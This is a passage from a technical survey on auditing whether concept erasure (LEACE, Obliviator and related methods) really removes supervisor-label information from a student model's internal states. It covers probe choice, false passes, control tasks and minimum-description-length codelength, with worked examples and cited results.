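The class means differ again on new inputs because of sampling error. According to an estimate by He and colleagues, this error grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of items used for fitting. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) isolated the effect in a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a concept designed to occupy a single direction. The simulation used a simpler relative of LEACE that removes the difference between the sample means.

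| Items used to fit the eraser | AUROC on independent data |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 |

When the eraser was given the true direction, fresh probes found no remaining supervisor information, so any information left after erasing an estimated direction came from estimation error. On two real datasets, fitting the eraser on more items lowered the probes' AUROC but did not bring it to chance. It fell from a median of 0.838 with 200 items to 0.639 with 17,206 on one dataset, and from 0.844 with 500 items to 0.722 with 11,564 on the other.

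Arithmetic precision can also affect a probe's score. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (2026) applied LEACE to the features of an image network. A linear probe trained by gradient descent scored about 0.51 on the erased features, but a probe solved in closed form scored 0.83 to 0.96 when both the eraser and the probe used single-precision numbers. Rounding error caused the difference, and the closed-form probe also scored about 0.51 at every other precision tested. The paper recommends fitting erasers in double precision and auditing them with a closed-form probe. Even with a double-precision eraser, probe accuracy on held-out data was 0.585 to 0.598.

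### How erased information returns downstream

A language model keeps a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer, and its attention sub-layers copy information between tokens. If an eraser edits only the last token, where the student forms its answer, the next attention sub-layer can copy the weak label back from earlier tokens. Later layers can also recompute it from the question. For example, if the supervisor fails on long questions, any layer that still has access to the question's length can work out where the supervisor is likely to be wrong.

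A linear eraser leaves a third route open, because later layers are nonlinear. In the invented case, the one number that LEACE leaves, *x*, is 0.5 or −1.5 where the supervisor said yes and 1.5 or −0.5 where it said no. Now consider

1 − 2·max(0, x + 1.5) + 4·max(0, x + 0.5) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5)

This expression equals +1 where the supervisor's label is yes and −1 where it is no. Each max(0, ·) term is one neuron, so three neurons in the next layer would make all 2,000 weak labels linearly readable again. A frozen student may not contain these neurons, but further training on weak labels would encourage them to form.

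Information erased from a trained network's internal states can become decodable again in later layers, though not always completely. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent from the model's internal states. One attention sub-layer later, a linear probe explained 90.9% of the measure's variance, compared with 91.2% without the erasure. The erasure also lowered the share of variance explained for redshift by 0.105 at the first block's output and by 0.054 at the end of the encoder, so redshift recovered only partly. The paper leaves open whether the model rebuilt the erased representation or formed a different one.

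*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested the same thing systematically in the language model BERT. Its method removed the distinction between parts of speech from one layer at a time, then trained new probes on all later layers. When the words were visible in the input, these probes scored only 5.72 to 12.69 points below normal after removal from one of the first seven layers, and 16.57 to 46.39 points below normal after removal from a later layer. When a mask hid the word and BERT had to infer its part of speech from context, the later probes scored only 32.7% to 42.1% after removal from the second layer, close to the 31.8% expected from always guessing the most common class. Recovery therefore seems to depend on whether the rest of the network still has a source for the information. One possible source is the special marker tokens that BERT adds to each text, which the edit left untouched.

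In a smaller experiment, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained a probe to detect text that the language model Pythia-70M had memorized, and removed the probe's direction at the fourth layer. At that layer, the gap between the probe's scores for memorized and other text fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but it partly recovered by the sixth layer.

Even without erasure, the best layer to probe is hard to guess. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), instructions to avoid a concept made that concept easier to decode in roughly the first four layers, but the effect then faded. An auditor who probed only the last layer would have missed most of the effect.

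### The procedure

1. **Freeze the student.** The eraser is part of the student if it runs whenever the student does, so it stays switched on. Random elements of training, such as dropout, go off.

2. **Collect states from the edited network.** The auditor runs the student on all audit items and records its states at the erased layer and at every later one. Applying the eraser afterwards to states saved from the unedited student would miss what the later layers do with the edit. The useful token positions are the last one before the answer, any marker tokens that the eraser skipped, and an average over the question. If developers erase at several layers, they should fit the erasers in sequence, as Belrose and colleagues do in a procedure called concept scrubbing: fit the first eraser, apply it, run the next layer on the edited states and fit the next one there. Erasers fitted separately to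 the unedited states may fail when they run together.

3. **Train linear probes from scratch.** Each probe predicts the weak label among items with the same true answer. A suitable choice is logistic regression on standardized states, in double precision, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because in 768 dimensions a linear probe can fit any labels whatever on 769 items in general position. Its loss has a single best solution, so new random seeds change nothing if the solver converges, and the auditor should redraw the training items instead. Probes that depend on their starting weights, including the stronger nonlinear ones, need several seeds. An adversarially trained student also varies with its own seed; if the developers can train several, each needs its own audit.

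4. **Choose on validation items.** Suppose the student has 32 layers and the eraser sits at layer 20. That leaves 13 layers, and with three token positions and five penalty strengths the auditor has 195 candidate probes per truth class. The validation items pick one for each class.

5. **Test once.** The chosen probes score the test items a single time, and the auditor reports the AUROC of each truth class beside its noise level.

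6. **Repeat after every change to the student.** *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) removed the neurons that represented locations from a small language model and retrained it for eight epochs. The concept reappeared in the late layers and also in the middle ones. An audit that had covered only the layers where the concept used to be would have missed part of the return.

### False passes and false alarms

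| What the auditor sees | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe at exactly 0.500 in every run | The test items fitted the eraser | Score new items |
| A score well below 0.5 | Eraser, probe and test share items | Use separate items for each |
| Chance after erasure and also before it | The probe is too weak or has too few training items | Strengthen it until it finds the label in the unerased student |
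| Chance, with the student's own accuracy gone | Erasure destroyed the task along with the label | Compare accuracy before and after |
| Above chance on validation items only | Selection among many probes | Use the single test result |
| Above chance, but falling as the eraser gets more fitting items | Estimation error in the eraser | Refit with more items |
| Above chance to the same degree in a model trained only on the truth | Features of the questions, not the weak labels | Run the audit on both models |

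A probe score below 0.5 is not a sign of thorough erasure. Suppose a LEACE eraser is fitted on 1,000 balanced items, and the auditor trains a probe on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200, with both subsets also balanced. The class means match over all 1,000 items, so any difference between them in the 800 must be offset by an opposite difference, four times as large, in the 200. The probe learns the direction of the difference in the 800 and therefore ranks the test items backwards. Scores below chance also occurred among the strengthened adversaries, where one attacker for gender got only 42.8% right. Elazar and Goldberg treat that score as the same amount of leakage as 57.2%, the accuracy that reversing the attacker's answers would give.

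Other false passes come from how researchers choose which version of an eraser to report. Iterative erasers produce a series of progressively edited states. Avitan and colleagues describe scoring each stage on the test items and reporting the one whose leakage is closest to chance, within a limit on damage to other information. Choosing by test score pulls the reported leakage towards zero. A second held-out set can expose the problem. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested many ways to remove demographic information from a classifier of chest radiographs. Three configurations with several adversaries left demographic AUROCs of 0.521 to 0.771, against 0.961 without erasure. The strongest of the three passed the study's criterion on the test data but failed it on the development data. The study also included a model with constant output, which scored 0.502 on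 the demographic label but only 0.500 on the diagnosis, so it removed the demographic information without being able to diagnose.

Fine-tuning can also falsely suggest that information survived erasure. In its experiments on image features, *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* let one block before the frozen eraser adapt, and accuracy on the erased target reached 0.917 after ten training steps. But a model with no eraser and a model with a random edit of the same size adapted at the same rate, so the speed of recovery cannot be used to measure what the eraser left behind.

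The last check in the table compares the student with a model trained only on the truth, to help determine where a residue came from. Networks pick up information that their training task doesn't require. Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment classifier, trained without an adversary, let an attacker predict race 64.5% of the time, although race and sentiment were unrelated in its data. Likewise, a probe may be able to predict the supervisor's errors from a model that never saw a weak label, for instance by using question length. A residue that is equally strong in both models is no evidence that the student learned it from the supervisor's labels.

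## Probing for nonlinear traces

A student model can pass every linear check and still encode its supervisor's answers nonlinearly. Linear guardedness requires only that the class means be equal. Two groups of states with the same mean can still differ in spread or in how their coordinates vary together, and a classifier with a curved boundary or several linear ones can then tell them apart.

In the invented case, the true answer is yes for 1,000 audit items, of which the supervisor got 250 wrong and 750 right. Suppose the eraser works within each truth class and succeeds, so that the states in both groups average 0 along some direction. Suppose also that the values along that direction are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.5 among the errors and 1 among the rest. A linear probe then has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe that scores each item by its distance from 0 has an AUROC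 of (2/π) × arctan(1.5), or about 0.63, far above the 0.54 that chance could plausibly produce in a class of this size.

Avitan and colleagues found traces of this kind in language models. They applied LEACE in 39 settings, pairing 13 models with three concepts: gender, the safety of a reply, and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A new nonlinear probe was still 18.6 percentage points more accurate, on average, than always guessing the most common class. When they also removed the two directions in which the classes' spreads differed most, the average advantage fell to 8.9 points. It was 14.8 points for gender, 11.5 for safety, and practically zero for sycophancy. An auditor cannot know in advance which of these cases a weak label will resemble.

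### What each kind of probe can catch

A *multilayer perceptron* is a small neural network. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, such as max(0, ·). Two units are enough for the example above, because max(0, *z*) + max(0, −*z*) is the distance of *z* from 0. The first layer learns its own weighted sums, so the network can find a trace along any direction, but it is trained by gradient descent, and the result depends on its starting weights.

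Kernel machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers work from distances between states. A support vector machine with a radial (RBF) kernel scores a state by its similarity to selected training states, and similarity falls smoothly with distance. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the most common label among the closest training items. Both can recover the weak label from the four separate points that LEACE leaves in the invented case, whatever the order of the points. Both do worse when states vary in ways unrelated to the label. Suppose the trace with the unequal spreads is one of 768 independent coordinates, and the other 767 are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise contributes about 1,534 to the squared distance between two items, give or take 78. Comparing an error with a correct item, instead of two correct items, adds only 1.25, so the nearest neighbours are practically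 random. Real states vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates, so this problem is usually less severe.

*Boosted trees* are a sequence of small decision trees, each trained to correct the ones before it. A tree splits the items by comparing one coordinate at a time with a cut-off. A cut depends only on the order of the values, so trees can detect a tiny displacement that a penalized linear probe would miss. They do badly when a trace is spread thinly over many coordinates. If the direction in the example mixes all 768 coordinates equally, the variance of each coordinate is 1.0016 among the errors and 1 among the rest, and no single cut helps much. Rotating the states to their principal components before training may concentrate the trace again.

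An auditor can also test for differences in spread with a smaller probe. A probe on all squares and products of 768 coordinates would have 295,296 inputs, too many for most audits. The auditor can instead find the few directions in which the two groups' covariances differ most, square each state's position along them, and fit a logistic regression to the squares. Avitan and colleagues use such directions for erasure. They don't go beyond covariance because they consider covariance differences stable to estimate from about 7,000 examples, unlike higher-order differences.

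### How recent erasure studies test themselves

Most erasure studies report a probe's accuracy next to the share of the most common class. This works when the classes are balanced, but it works poorly for the weak label within a truth class, where 75% of items already carry the same label. In the example with unequal spreads, the AUROC is 0.63 but the best possible classifier is only 76.5% accurate, so an auditor who looked at accuracy alone would probably dismiss the leak.

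To test MANCE, their own eraser, Avitan and colleagues trained a new network with 128 hidden units for 200 steps. With their best variant, this probe scored 1.6 points above the baseline when erasure could lower accuracy on a control concept by at most one point, and 0.0 points above it when the limit was ten. But the eraser repeatedly trains networks with 512 hidden units for 800 steps and edits the states to defeat them. The audit probe was new but weaker than those networks, so its failure is weaker evidence of erasure than it seems. Avitan and colleagues also count a setting as erased if the probe is within half a point of the baseline, while the standard error of an accuracy near 50% on their 2,400 test items is about one point.

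Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trained various nonlinear probes and reported the highest accuracy among them. After the best earlier eraser was applied, probe accuracy for gender or race was still 12 to 14 points above chance on states from a fine-tuned BERT, depending on the dataset, and 8 to 12 points above chance on states from the original BERT. Akbari and colleagues explain that erasers using kernels fall short because they map the states into a larger space and erase linearly there. This blocks probes that are linear in that space, but not probes that are nonlinear in it or use a different space.

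Their own method, Obliviator, reached chance in all these tests. It trains an encoder to minimize the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that, with suitable kernels, is zero only if two variables are independent. Yet when Avitan and colleagues applied Obliviator to their 39 settings, a newly trained probe still scored an average of 4.3 points above the baseline under the strictest limit on damage and 2.7 points above it under the loosest. Their study used different models and concepts, so the two results don't contradict each other, but Obliviator's original success did not carry over to these settings.

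In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham train an encoder to lower HSIC while a decoder reconstructs the original state from the erased state and the concept label. Their main probe has five hidden layers of 128 units, and they report the strongest of three restarts. They point out that much earlier work used a single layer of 100 units, which understates leakage. However, they trained five erasers for each configuration and reported the one with the best balance of usefulness and leakage, which favours low leakage readings.

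They also gave the erased states to three further kinds of probe. The table shows how often each one identified the concept, in percent.

| Probe | Gender, biographies | Dialect, tweets labeled for mentions | Dialect, tweets labeled for sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common class | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Network with four layers | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
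| Nearest neighbours | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

No probe family is strongest on every dataset. On the tweets labeled for mentions, the network alone would have given a leak of 2.8 points, while nearest neighbours gave 7.2. Simai and colleagues conclude that their main findings do not depend on the probe family. That is fair for two of the datasets, but on this one the measured leak varies by a factor of more than two between families.

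They then tested for dependence without a classifier, by computing HSIC between the erased states and the concept on held-out tweets. They shuffled the labels 500 times to estimate chance levels and repeated the test on 20 separate subsamples. With 1,000 tweets per subsample, the test never detected a dependence. With 2,000, it detected one in 4 of 20 subsamples on each tweet dataset, where chance alone would give about one. With 5,000, it did so in 13 subsamples on one dataset and 10 on the other. The eraser should have passed this test easily because it had been trained to lower HSIC, but a leak still appeared once the sample was large enough, and an audit with 2,000 items would usually have missed it.

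Simai and colleagues also ran their stronger probe on earlier erasers, including LEOPARD, which had reduced gender prediction to near chance in its original study. On the biographies, every earlier eraser except Obliviator either lost substantially more accuracy on occupations or leaked considerably more information about gender than their method.

### A trace that only the trees found

A linear probe can also fail simply because the trace is tiny. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in an autoencoder small enough to follow by hand. It compresses 16 features, each present in 10% of inputs, into four numbers and reconstructs the features from them. They first froze the encoder and trained the output for one feature, B, to stay near zero. Then they unfroze the encoder and trained only the other 15 outputs. This is output suppression in a toy network, not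 concept erasure, but it raises the same question of what remains inside the network.

The further training shrank B's contribution to the state about eightyfold, because B disturbed the reconstruction of the other features. A control run with the same training, but with B set to zero in every input, left B's contribution unchanged. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether B is present, averaged over 30 networks. For the last column, random noise was added to the states before the trees were trained and tested, at 10% of the root-mean-square value of the states before suppression.

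| Network | Linear probe | Boosted trees | Boosted trees, noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder still frozen | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Other outputs trained, B in the inputs | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Other outputs trained, B set to zero | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |

In the second row, the trees perform above chance, although the linear probe does not. The trees seem to detect B on the inputs where none of the other 15 features is present, which make up 0.9¹⁵, or 20.6%, of the total. On these inputs, the state is exactly zero without B and slightly off zero with it. A probe that detected B only on these inputs and guessed on all others would have an AUROC of 0.68, close to the measured 0.718.

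In the third row, the linear AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.702 although B's contribution had not changed. The other features' contributions had changed, and the linear probe could no longer separate the contributions as well. An auditor using only linear probes would have recorded a partial loss of information, while the trees show practically none.

With noise, the AUROC in the second row falls to about 0.50, so the remaining trace is small compared with the noise, and anything reading the states through that noise could not use it. The information may still be there, because the network computes on clean states, a later layer can multiply a tiny displacement by a large weight, and further training can enlarge it. The 10% noise level was also a choice, which Samanta and colleagues describe as a stress test and not as a model of naturally occurring noise.

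Noise can also hide information that nobody has tried to remove. In another 30 networks, whose encoders had been trained freely from the start, noise lowered the trees' AUROC from 0.904 to 0.753 before suppression and from 0.777 to 0.585 afterwards. An auditor who uses a noise test should therefore also run it on the unerased student and try several noise levels. If the student will run at low numerical precision, probing the rounded states is more realistic than adding noise.

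### When the probe does the supervisor's work

Stronger probes recover more supervisor information, but beyond some point their results no longer reflect what the student learned. If a supervisor always gives the same answer to the same question, and the student's states still distinguish all the questions, then those states determine every weak label, even if the student learned nothing about its supervisor. A probe with unlimited capacity would identify the question from the state, compute the supervisor's answer and reach an AUROC of 1. It would do the same with a student that had never seen a weak label, or with the question text alone.

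In practice, a modest probe can predict the supervisor's errors without copying the supervisor if the student represents a feature that correlates with those errors, such as question length. The five-layer network of Simai and colleagues has about 165,000 weights when it reads states with 768 coordinates, while the smallest GPT-2 has over 100 million. But the probe starts from features the student has already computed and needs to learn only the last step.

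An eraser could bring an unlimited probe down to chance only by blurring the questions together until each state was equally compatible with either weak label, given the truth. This would destroy part of the input. Blocking a pooled probe as well would remove some information about the truth, because the truth predicts the weak label. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues tied a concept to one of three hidden numbers, with varying strength, and then erased the concept. Leakage stayed at chance throughout, and the two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the tied number became harder to recover as the link grew stronger.

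An audit therefore has to specify how much work a probe may do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class of predictors. For a weak-label audit, their definition becomes

usable information = (lowest loss given the truth alone) − (lowest loss given the truth and the state),

where both minima run over the same class of probes. With the loss in bits, the result is the number of bits per item that those probes can extract. In the invented case, the weak label still holds 0.81 bits of uncertainty once the truth is known, and an unlimited probe extracts all of it from any state that identifies the question. Smaller classes may extract less. The next section's codelength adds the cost of learning the probe from limited data.

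A network can increase usable information just by transforming its states. If we leave the truth out of the formula, the single number that LEACE leaves in the invented case contains 0 bits of usable information about the weak label for linear probes, which is what linear guardedness means. Three neurons in the next layer can turn that number into one from which a linear probe can extract 1 bit per item, the maximum. An unlimited probe could already extract that bit from the original number.

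Even a probe that could in principle undo an edit may fail to do so. Simai and colleagues tested a steering method called MiMiC, which applies an invertible map to a language model's states to make its text less toxic. Fresh probes identified toxic prompts from the edited states 71.3% of the time, almost exactly the 71.4% that the prompt's topic alone allowed. When the researchers undid the map analytically, fresh probes reached 84.9%, against 86.8% for untouched states. The edit had therefore made most of the information inaccessible to the probes without destroying it, and an auditor who saw only the first result could have concluded that everything beyond the topic had been erased.

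### Control tasks and reference probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe itself contributes. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the probe to predict it. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can succeed on this control task only by memorizing which word goes with which tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They found that popular probes on ELMo's states had low selectivity.

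The method needs adjusting for weak labels. Words recur, so a memorized tag helps on the test set, but each audit question appears only once. Random labels for individual questions would therefore leave every probe at chance on new items. An auditor can instead group the questions by topic or template and reverse the true answer in a randomly chosen quarter of the groups. This creates an artificial supervisor with about 75% accuracy, whose labels the student has never seen. If the probe predicts the artificial errors as well as the real ones, it can learn an arbitrary pattern of errors from the content of the questions, so its success on the real weak labels is no evidence that the student retained anything.

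A second small model, trained like the supervisor but from a different random initialization, is a stricter control. The two models will share many errors, so only the items on which they disagree are informative.

Control tasks test the probe, while *reference probes* test the student. The auditor trains the same kind of probe, on the same items, with three other inputs:

- **Plain input features**, such as question length, word counts or a standard text embedding. Their score shows how predictable the supervisor's errors are without the student.
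- **The student before weak training.** This measures what the pretrained model already offered and needs no trusted labels for training. It probably understates recomputation, because training on any version of the task sharpens relevant features.
- **A student trained on the ground truth**, with the same architecture and training length. This is the closest comparison, but it uses the most trusted labels.

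Suppose the readings in the invented case, averaged over the two truth classes, are as follows.

| Probe input | Conditional AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain input features | 0.58 |
| Student before weak training | 0.63 |
| Student trained on the ground truth | 0.65 |
| Student trained on weak labels, before erasure | 0.82 |
| Student trained on weak labels, after erasure | 0.70 |

The probe scores 0.70 on the erased student, but it also scores 0.65 on a model that never saw a weak label, so most of the student's margin over chance (0.5) could come from recomputation. The 0.05 gap between the models suggests that the student retained some supervisor information. The standard error of this gap would be about 0.02 if the two scores were independent, and it should be smaller here because both use the same test items.

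Subtracting scores can mislead, as it does with the truth-only baseline. The eraser may have damaged the features that allow recomputation while leaving some supervisor information in place, and the erased student could then score 0.65 as well. The stricter test is conditional probing with the truth-trained student's states as the baseline variable, which measures what the erased student's states add to them. Any second model may add a little, because two imperfect representations can hold more information than one. The auditor should therefore also measure what a second truth-trained student, with a different random seed, adds to the first, and count only the erased student's gain beyond that.

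### Choosing and reporting probe strength

The gap between the student and its references depends on the strength of the probe. A very weak probe scores 0.5 on all of them, and an unlimited one scores 1 on all of them because it can recompute the supervisor from any input that identifies the question. Only probes of intermediate strength can reveal retention, so a single probe can miss it by being too weak or too strong.

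1. **Fix the set of probes before looking at the erased states.** It should include a linear probe, a probe on squared positions along the directions where the spreads differ, a shallow and a deep network, an RBF kernel machine, nearest neighbours and boosted trees. The deep network should be at least as large, and train for at least as long, as any network the eraser trained against.
2. **Check that the probes can find a known trace.** Besides trying each probe on the unerased student, the auditor can plant a trace in a copy of the erased states, for example by stretching the supervisor errors by a factor of 1.5 along one direction. If none of the probes finds the planted trace, the audit cannot rule out a real one of that size.
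3. **Train every probe on the erased student and on the references.** The validation items then select the probe with the largest gain over the best reference, not the one with the highest score, and the shuffled labels that set the noise level go through the same selection.
4. **Stop strengthening the probes when plain input features score as high as the student.** Beyond that point, the score says little about the student.
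5. **Report the settings along with the scores.** These are the kind of probe, its size, the number of training items and restarts, and how well it fits its own training data.

How well a probe fits its training items helps to explain a null result. If it fits them perfectly but scores 0.5 on new items, it has memorized the training items and might find a trace with more data. If it cannot fit even the training items, it may be too small or badly trained. But if the same probe can fit the unerased states, the eraser has probably pushed items with opposite weak labels so close together that the probe cannot separate them. This is better evidence of erasure than a score at chance on new items alone.

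For the invented readings, an auditor might write: "Of seven kinds of probe, each trained on 6,000 items with three restarts, a network with one hidden layer gave the largest gain. Its conditional AUROC was 0.70 on the erased student and 0.65 on a student trained on the truth. No probe exceeded 0.72 on the erased student." Readers can then judge both the excess over the reference and the highest score any probe reached.

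## Measuring the residue in bits with minimum description length

A probe's accuracy or AUROC measures its performance after training, but not how many labels or how large a probe it took to reach that performance. Suppose probes on two erased students both reach a conditional AUROC of 0.70, but the first needs 100 labels and the second needs 5,000. Supervisor information is much easier to extract from the first student.

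*Minimum description length* (MDL) measures how well a probe predicts the weak labels from the student's states and how much effort that takes. It treats probing as sending data. A sender has the states and the labels, a receiver has only the states, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both hold a model that gives the correct label a probability *p*, an ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for that label. That is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, 0.15 bits at 90%, and 3.3 bits at 10%. The sum over all labels is the cross-entropy loss, so a probe that predicts the labels well also compresses them well.

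But the receiver does not have the trained probe, so the total number of bits must account for the probe too. This total is the *codelength*, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who holds the representations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) made codelength a standard probing measure and described two ways to account for the probe.

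### The online code

In the online code, the sender never transmits the probe. The two parties agree beforehand on its architecture, its starting weights and its training procedure, and they divide the *n* labels into blocks that end at positions t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. The sender transmits the first block with a uniform code, which costs log₂ *K* bits per label for *K* classes, or 1 bit for a yes or a no. Both parties then train the same probe on that block. The sender uses its probabilities to encode the second block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

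L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their states), for i = 1 to S − 1

Here θᵢ is the weights of the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. If the probe can learn the pattern from a few labels, every later block takes few bits to encode. Voita and Titov ended their first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the end point each time, reaching the full dataset with the eleventh block, so most blocks are about as long as all the earlier ones together.

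Each label tests a probe before it helps train the next one, so an auditor doesn't need separate training and test items for the probe. This saves trusted labels, but the audit must still exclude the items used to fit the eraser.

### The variational code

The variational code does charge for the probe's weights. The parties agree on a prior distribution α over the weights. Training then produces a second distribution, β, which describes how precisely the labels determine each weight. The codelength is

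L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_θ∼β [Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the number of bits it takes to describe how β differs from α. Weights that the labels barely constrain stay close to the prior and add few bits. The remaining term is the cross-entropy of the labels *y* given the states *x*, averaged over probes drawn from β. Training minimizes the sum, so the probe becomes more complicated only where that lowers the cross-entropy by more bits than it adds to the KL term.

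Voita and Titov say the choice between the codes depends on the investigator's needs. The online code works with any ordinary probe. The variational code requires a Bayesian probe and a different loss, but their version also removes unneeded neurons, which shows how large a probe the labels require. The variational code doesn't split the data into blocks, though its result depends on the prior.

For a small residue, the online code is probably the better choice. An erased student may save the sender only tens of bits, and a variational probe must describe its useful weights in fewer bits than that. If it can't, its shortest code ignores the states, and the auditor would record no leak. Voita and Titov's two codes agreed closely on about a million labels, but they note that earlier work on images had found the variational code much looser.

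### Real labels and random labels

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, with Hewitt and Liang's random word tags as the control task. The real task was to predict the part of speech of 950,028 words from 45 possible tags. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives results for real labels and control labels, with codelengths in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Online code, real / control | Variational code, real / control |
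|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 1, accuracy on the real labels and the random control labels differs by 5.6 percentage points, while the random labels take more than five times as many bits to encode. At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the random labels, but their code is 75% longer. The variational probe at layer 1 kept 55 and 35 units in its later layers for the real labels, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

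Codelength also gave more stable rankings than accuracy. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probes of different widths and depths. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels in eight of the ten settings, but the real labels had the shorter code in all ten. Across five random seeds, codelength ranked layers 1 and 2 in the same order every time, while the order by accuracy varied with the seed.

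However, only the rankings were stable across the ten settings. The online codelength at layer 1 varied from 87 to 96 kilobits for real labels and from 477 to 790 for control labels. The pattern in the real labels is strong and simple, so almost any probe finds it quickly. What remains after erasure is likely to be faint and hard to extract, so its codelength will probably depend on the probe, as it did for the control labels.

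### A worked audit

In the invented example, the true answer is yes for 1,000 audit items. The supervisor answered yes on 750 of them and no on 250. The auditor sends these 1,000 weak labels in four blocks, using a probe on the erased student's states. The table compares this code with one that uses only the supervisor's error rate.

| Labels | Probe trained on | Bits per label | Bits with the student's states | Bits with the error rate only | Saving |
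|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.84 | 84 | 81.1 | −2.9 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.80 | 160 | 162.3 | 2.3 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 labels | 0.74 | 444 | 486.8 | 42.8 |
| Total | | | 788 | 830.2 | 42.2 |

A uniform code would cost 1,000 bits, so an auditor who used it as the baseline would conclude that the student's states saved 212 bits. But a label that is yes 75% of the time carries only 0.811 bits of uncertainty, and anyone who knows the error rate can exploit that without looking at the student. After the uniform first block, such a person needs about 730 bits for the other 900 labels. The states therefore save 42 bits, or 0.04 per label. (A baseline that had to estimate the error rate from the labels already sent would cost two or three bits more.)

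The choice of baseline also affects comparisons between datasets. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) used the online code to measure how much language models encode about the gender and age of a text's writer. They drew 20,000 texts from each of several websites to make the samples equal in size. In the full data, men wrote 79% of the Reddit posts and 55% of the posts from Fitocracy, a fitness site. If the samples kept those shares, a code based only on the share would use 0.74 bits per gender label on Reddit and 0.99 on Fitocracy, a difference unrelated to the language model.

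### What a gain proves, and why it can be negative

A positive gain gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the states and the weak labels, which is how much knowing a state reduces uncertainty about the label. On average, no probe can encode the labels in fewer bits than the uncertainty that remains once the states are known. The error-rate code uses as many bits as the full uncertainty, so the expected saving cannot exceed the mutual information. In the worked audit, the first block saves nothing, so the 42 bits come from the remaining 900 labels, and the bound is 0.047 bits per label. The last block alone gives a higher bound, 0.071, because its probe had the most training data. If that probe's scores were normally distributed in both groups, with equal spreads, 0.071 bits would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.70.

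The bound holds on average, but a single sample can exceed it by luck. If the saving per label has a standard deviation of about 0.45 bits, the total over 900 labels has a standard error of about 14 bits. A total saving of 42 bits would be three standard errors above zero, but a saving of 15 bits could easily be noise.

The gain has no similar limit in the other direction. With 100 labels and 768 coordinates, a probe fits accidental patterns and makes confident mistakes, and a label it gave a 1% probability takes 6.6 bits to encode. In the second block of the worked audit, the probe does slightly worse than the error rate, so an auditor who stopped after 200 labels would report a gain of −2.9 bits from a student that does leak. A negative gain means that, on this many labels, the probe did not save enough bits to offset the extra bits used while it was learning. It is not evidence that the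 states are free of supervisor information.

The sender can limit the damage by sending one extra bit at the start of each block after the first, to indicate whether the block uses the probe or the error rate. In the worked audit, the three extra bits save 2.9 bits in the second block, so the total barely changes. But the code is now at most 3 bits longer than the error-rate code, however badly the probe overfits.

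### Conditioning on the truth

The worked audit conditions on the truth by using only items with the same true answer. To cover both classes at once, the auditor computes two online codes, one with a probe that receives only the true answer and another with a probe that also receives the student's state:

conditional gain = L(weak labels | truth) − L(weak labels | truth, states)

The number of bits saved by adding the student's states to a code that already uses the true answers, divided by the number of labels, is a lower bound on conditional leakage in bits. Suppose the figures are the same for questions whose true answer is no as for those whose true answer is yes. A uniform code for all 2,000 labels then takes 2,000 bits, a code that uses only the true answers takes about 1,660, and a code that uses both the true answers and the student's states takes about 1,576. The true answers save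 340 bits, and the states save another 84. An auditor who compared the code using both with the uniform code would have attributed all 424 bits to the states.

The two probes must be able to use the true answer equally well. The simplest way to ensure this is to train a separate probe for each true answer and add up the bits.

The same subtraction can account for what a probe could have worked out without the erased student. The auditor includes the states of a reference student, trained only on the truth, in both codes. Suppose the weak labels of one class take 812 bits to encode given the truth and the reference states, and 795 once the erased student's states are added. Then the erased student's states contribute at least 17 bits that the reference states lack, on average over such samples. The 795-bit code is longer than the 788 bits for the erased student alone, because the additional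 inputs gave the probe more to learn. This extra length makes the method conservative and may hide a small leak completely.

### Codelengths in erasure studies

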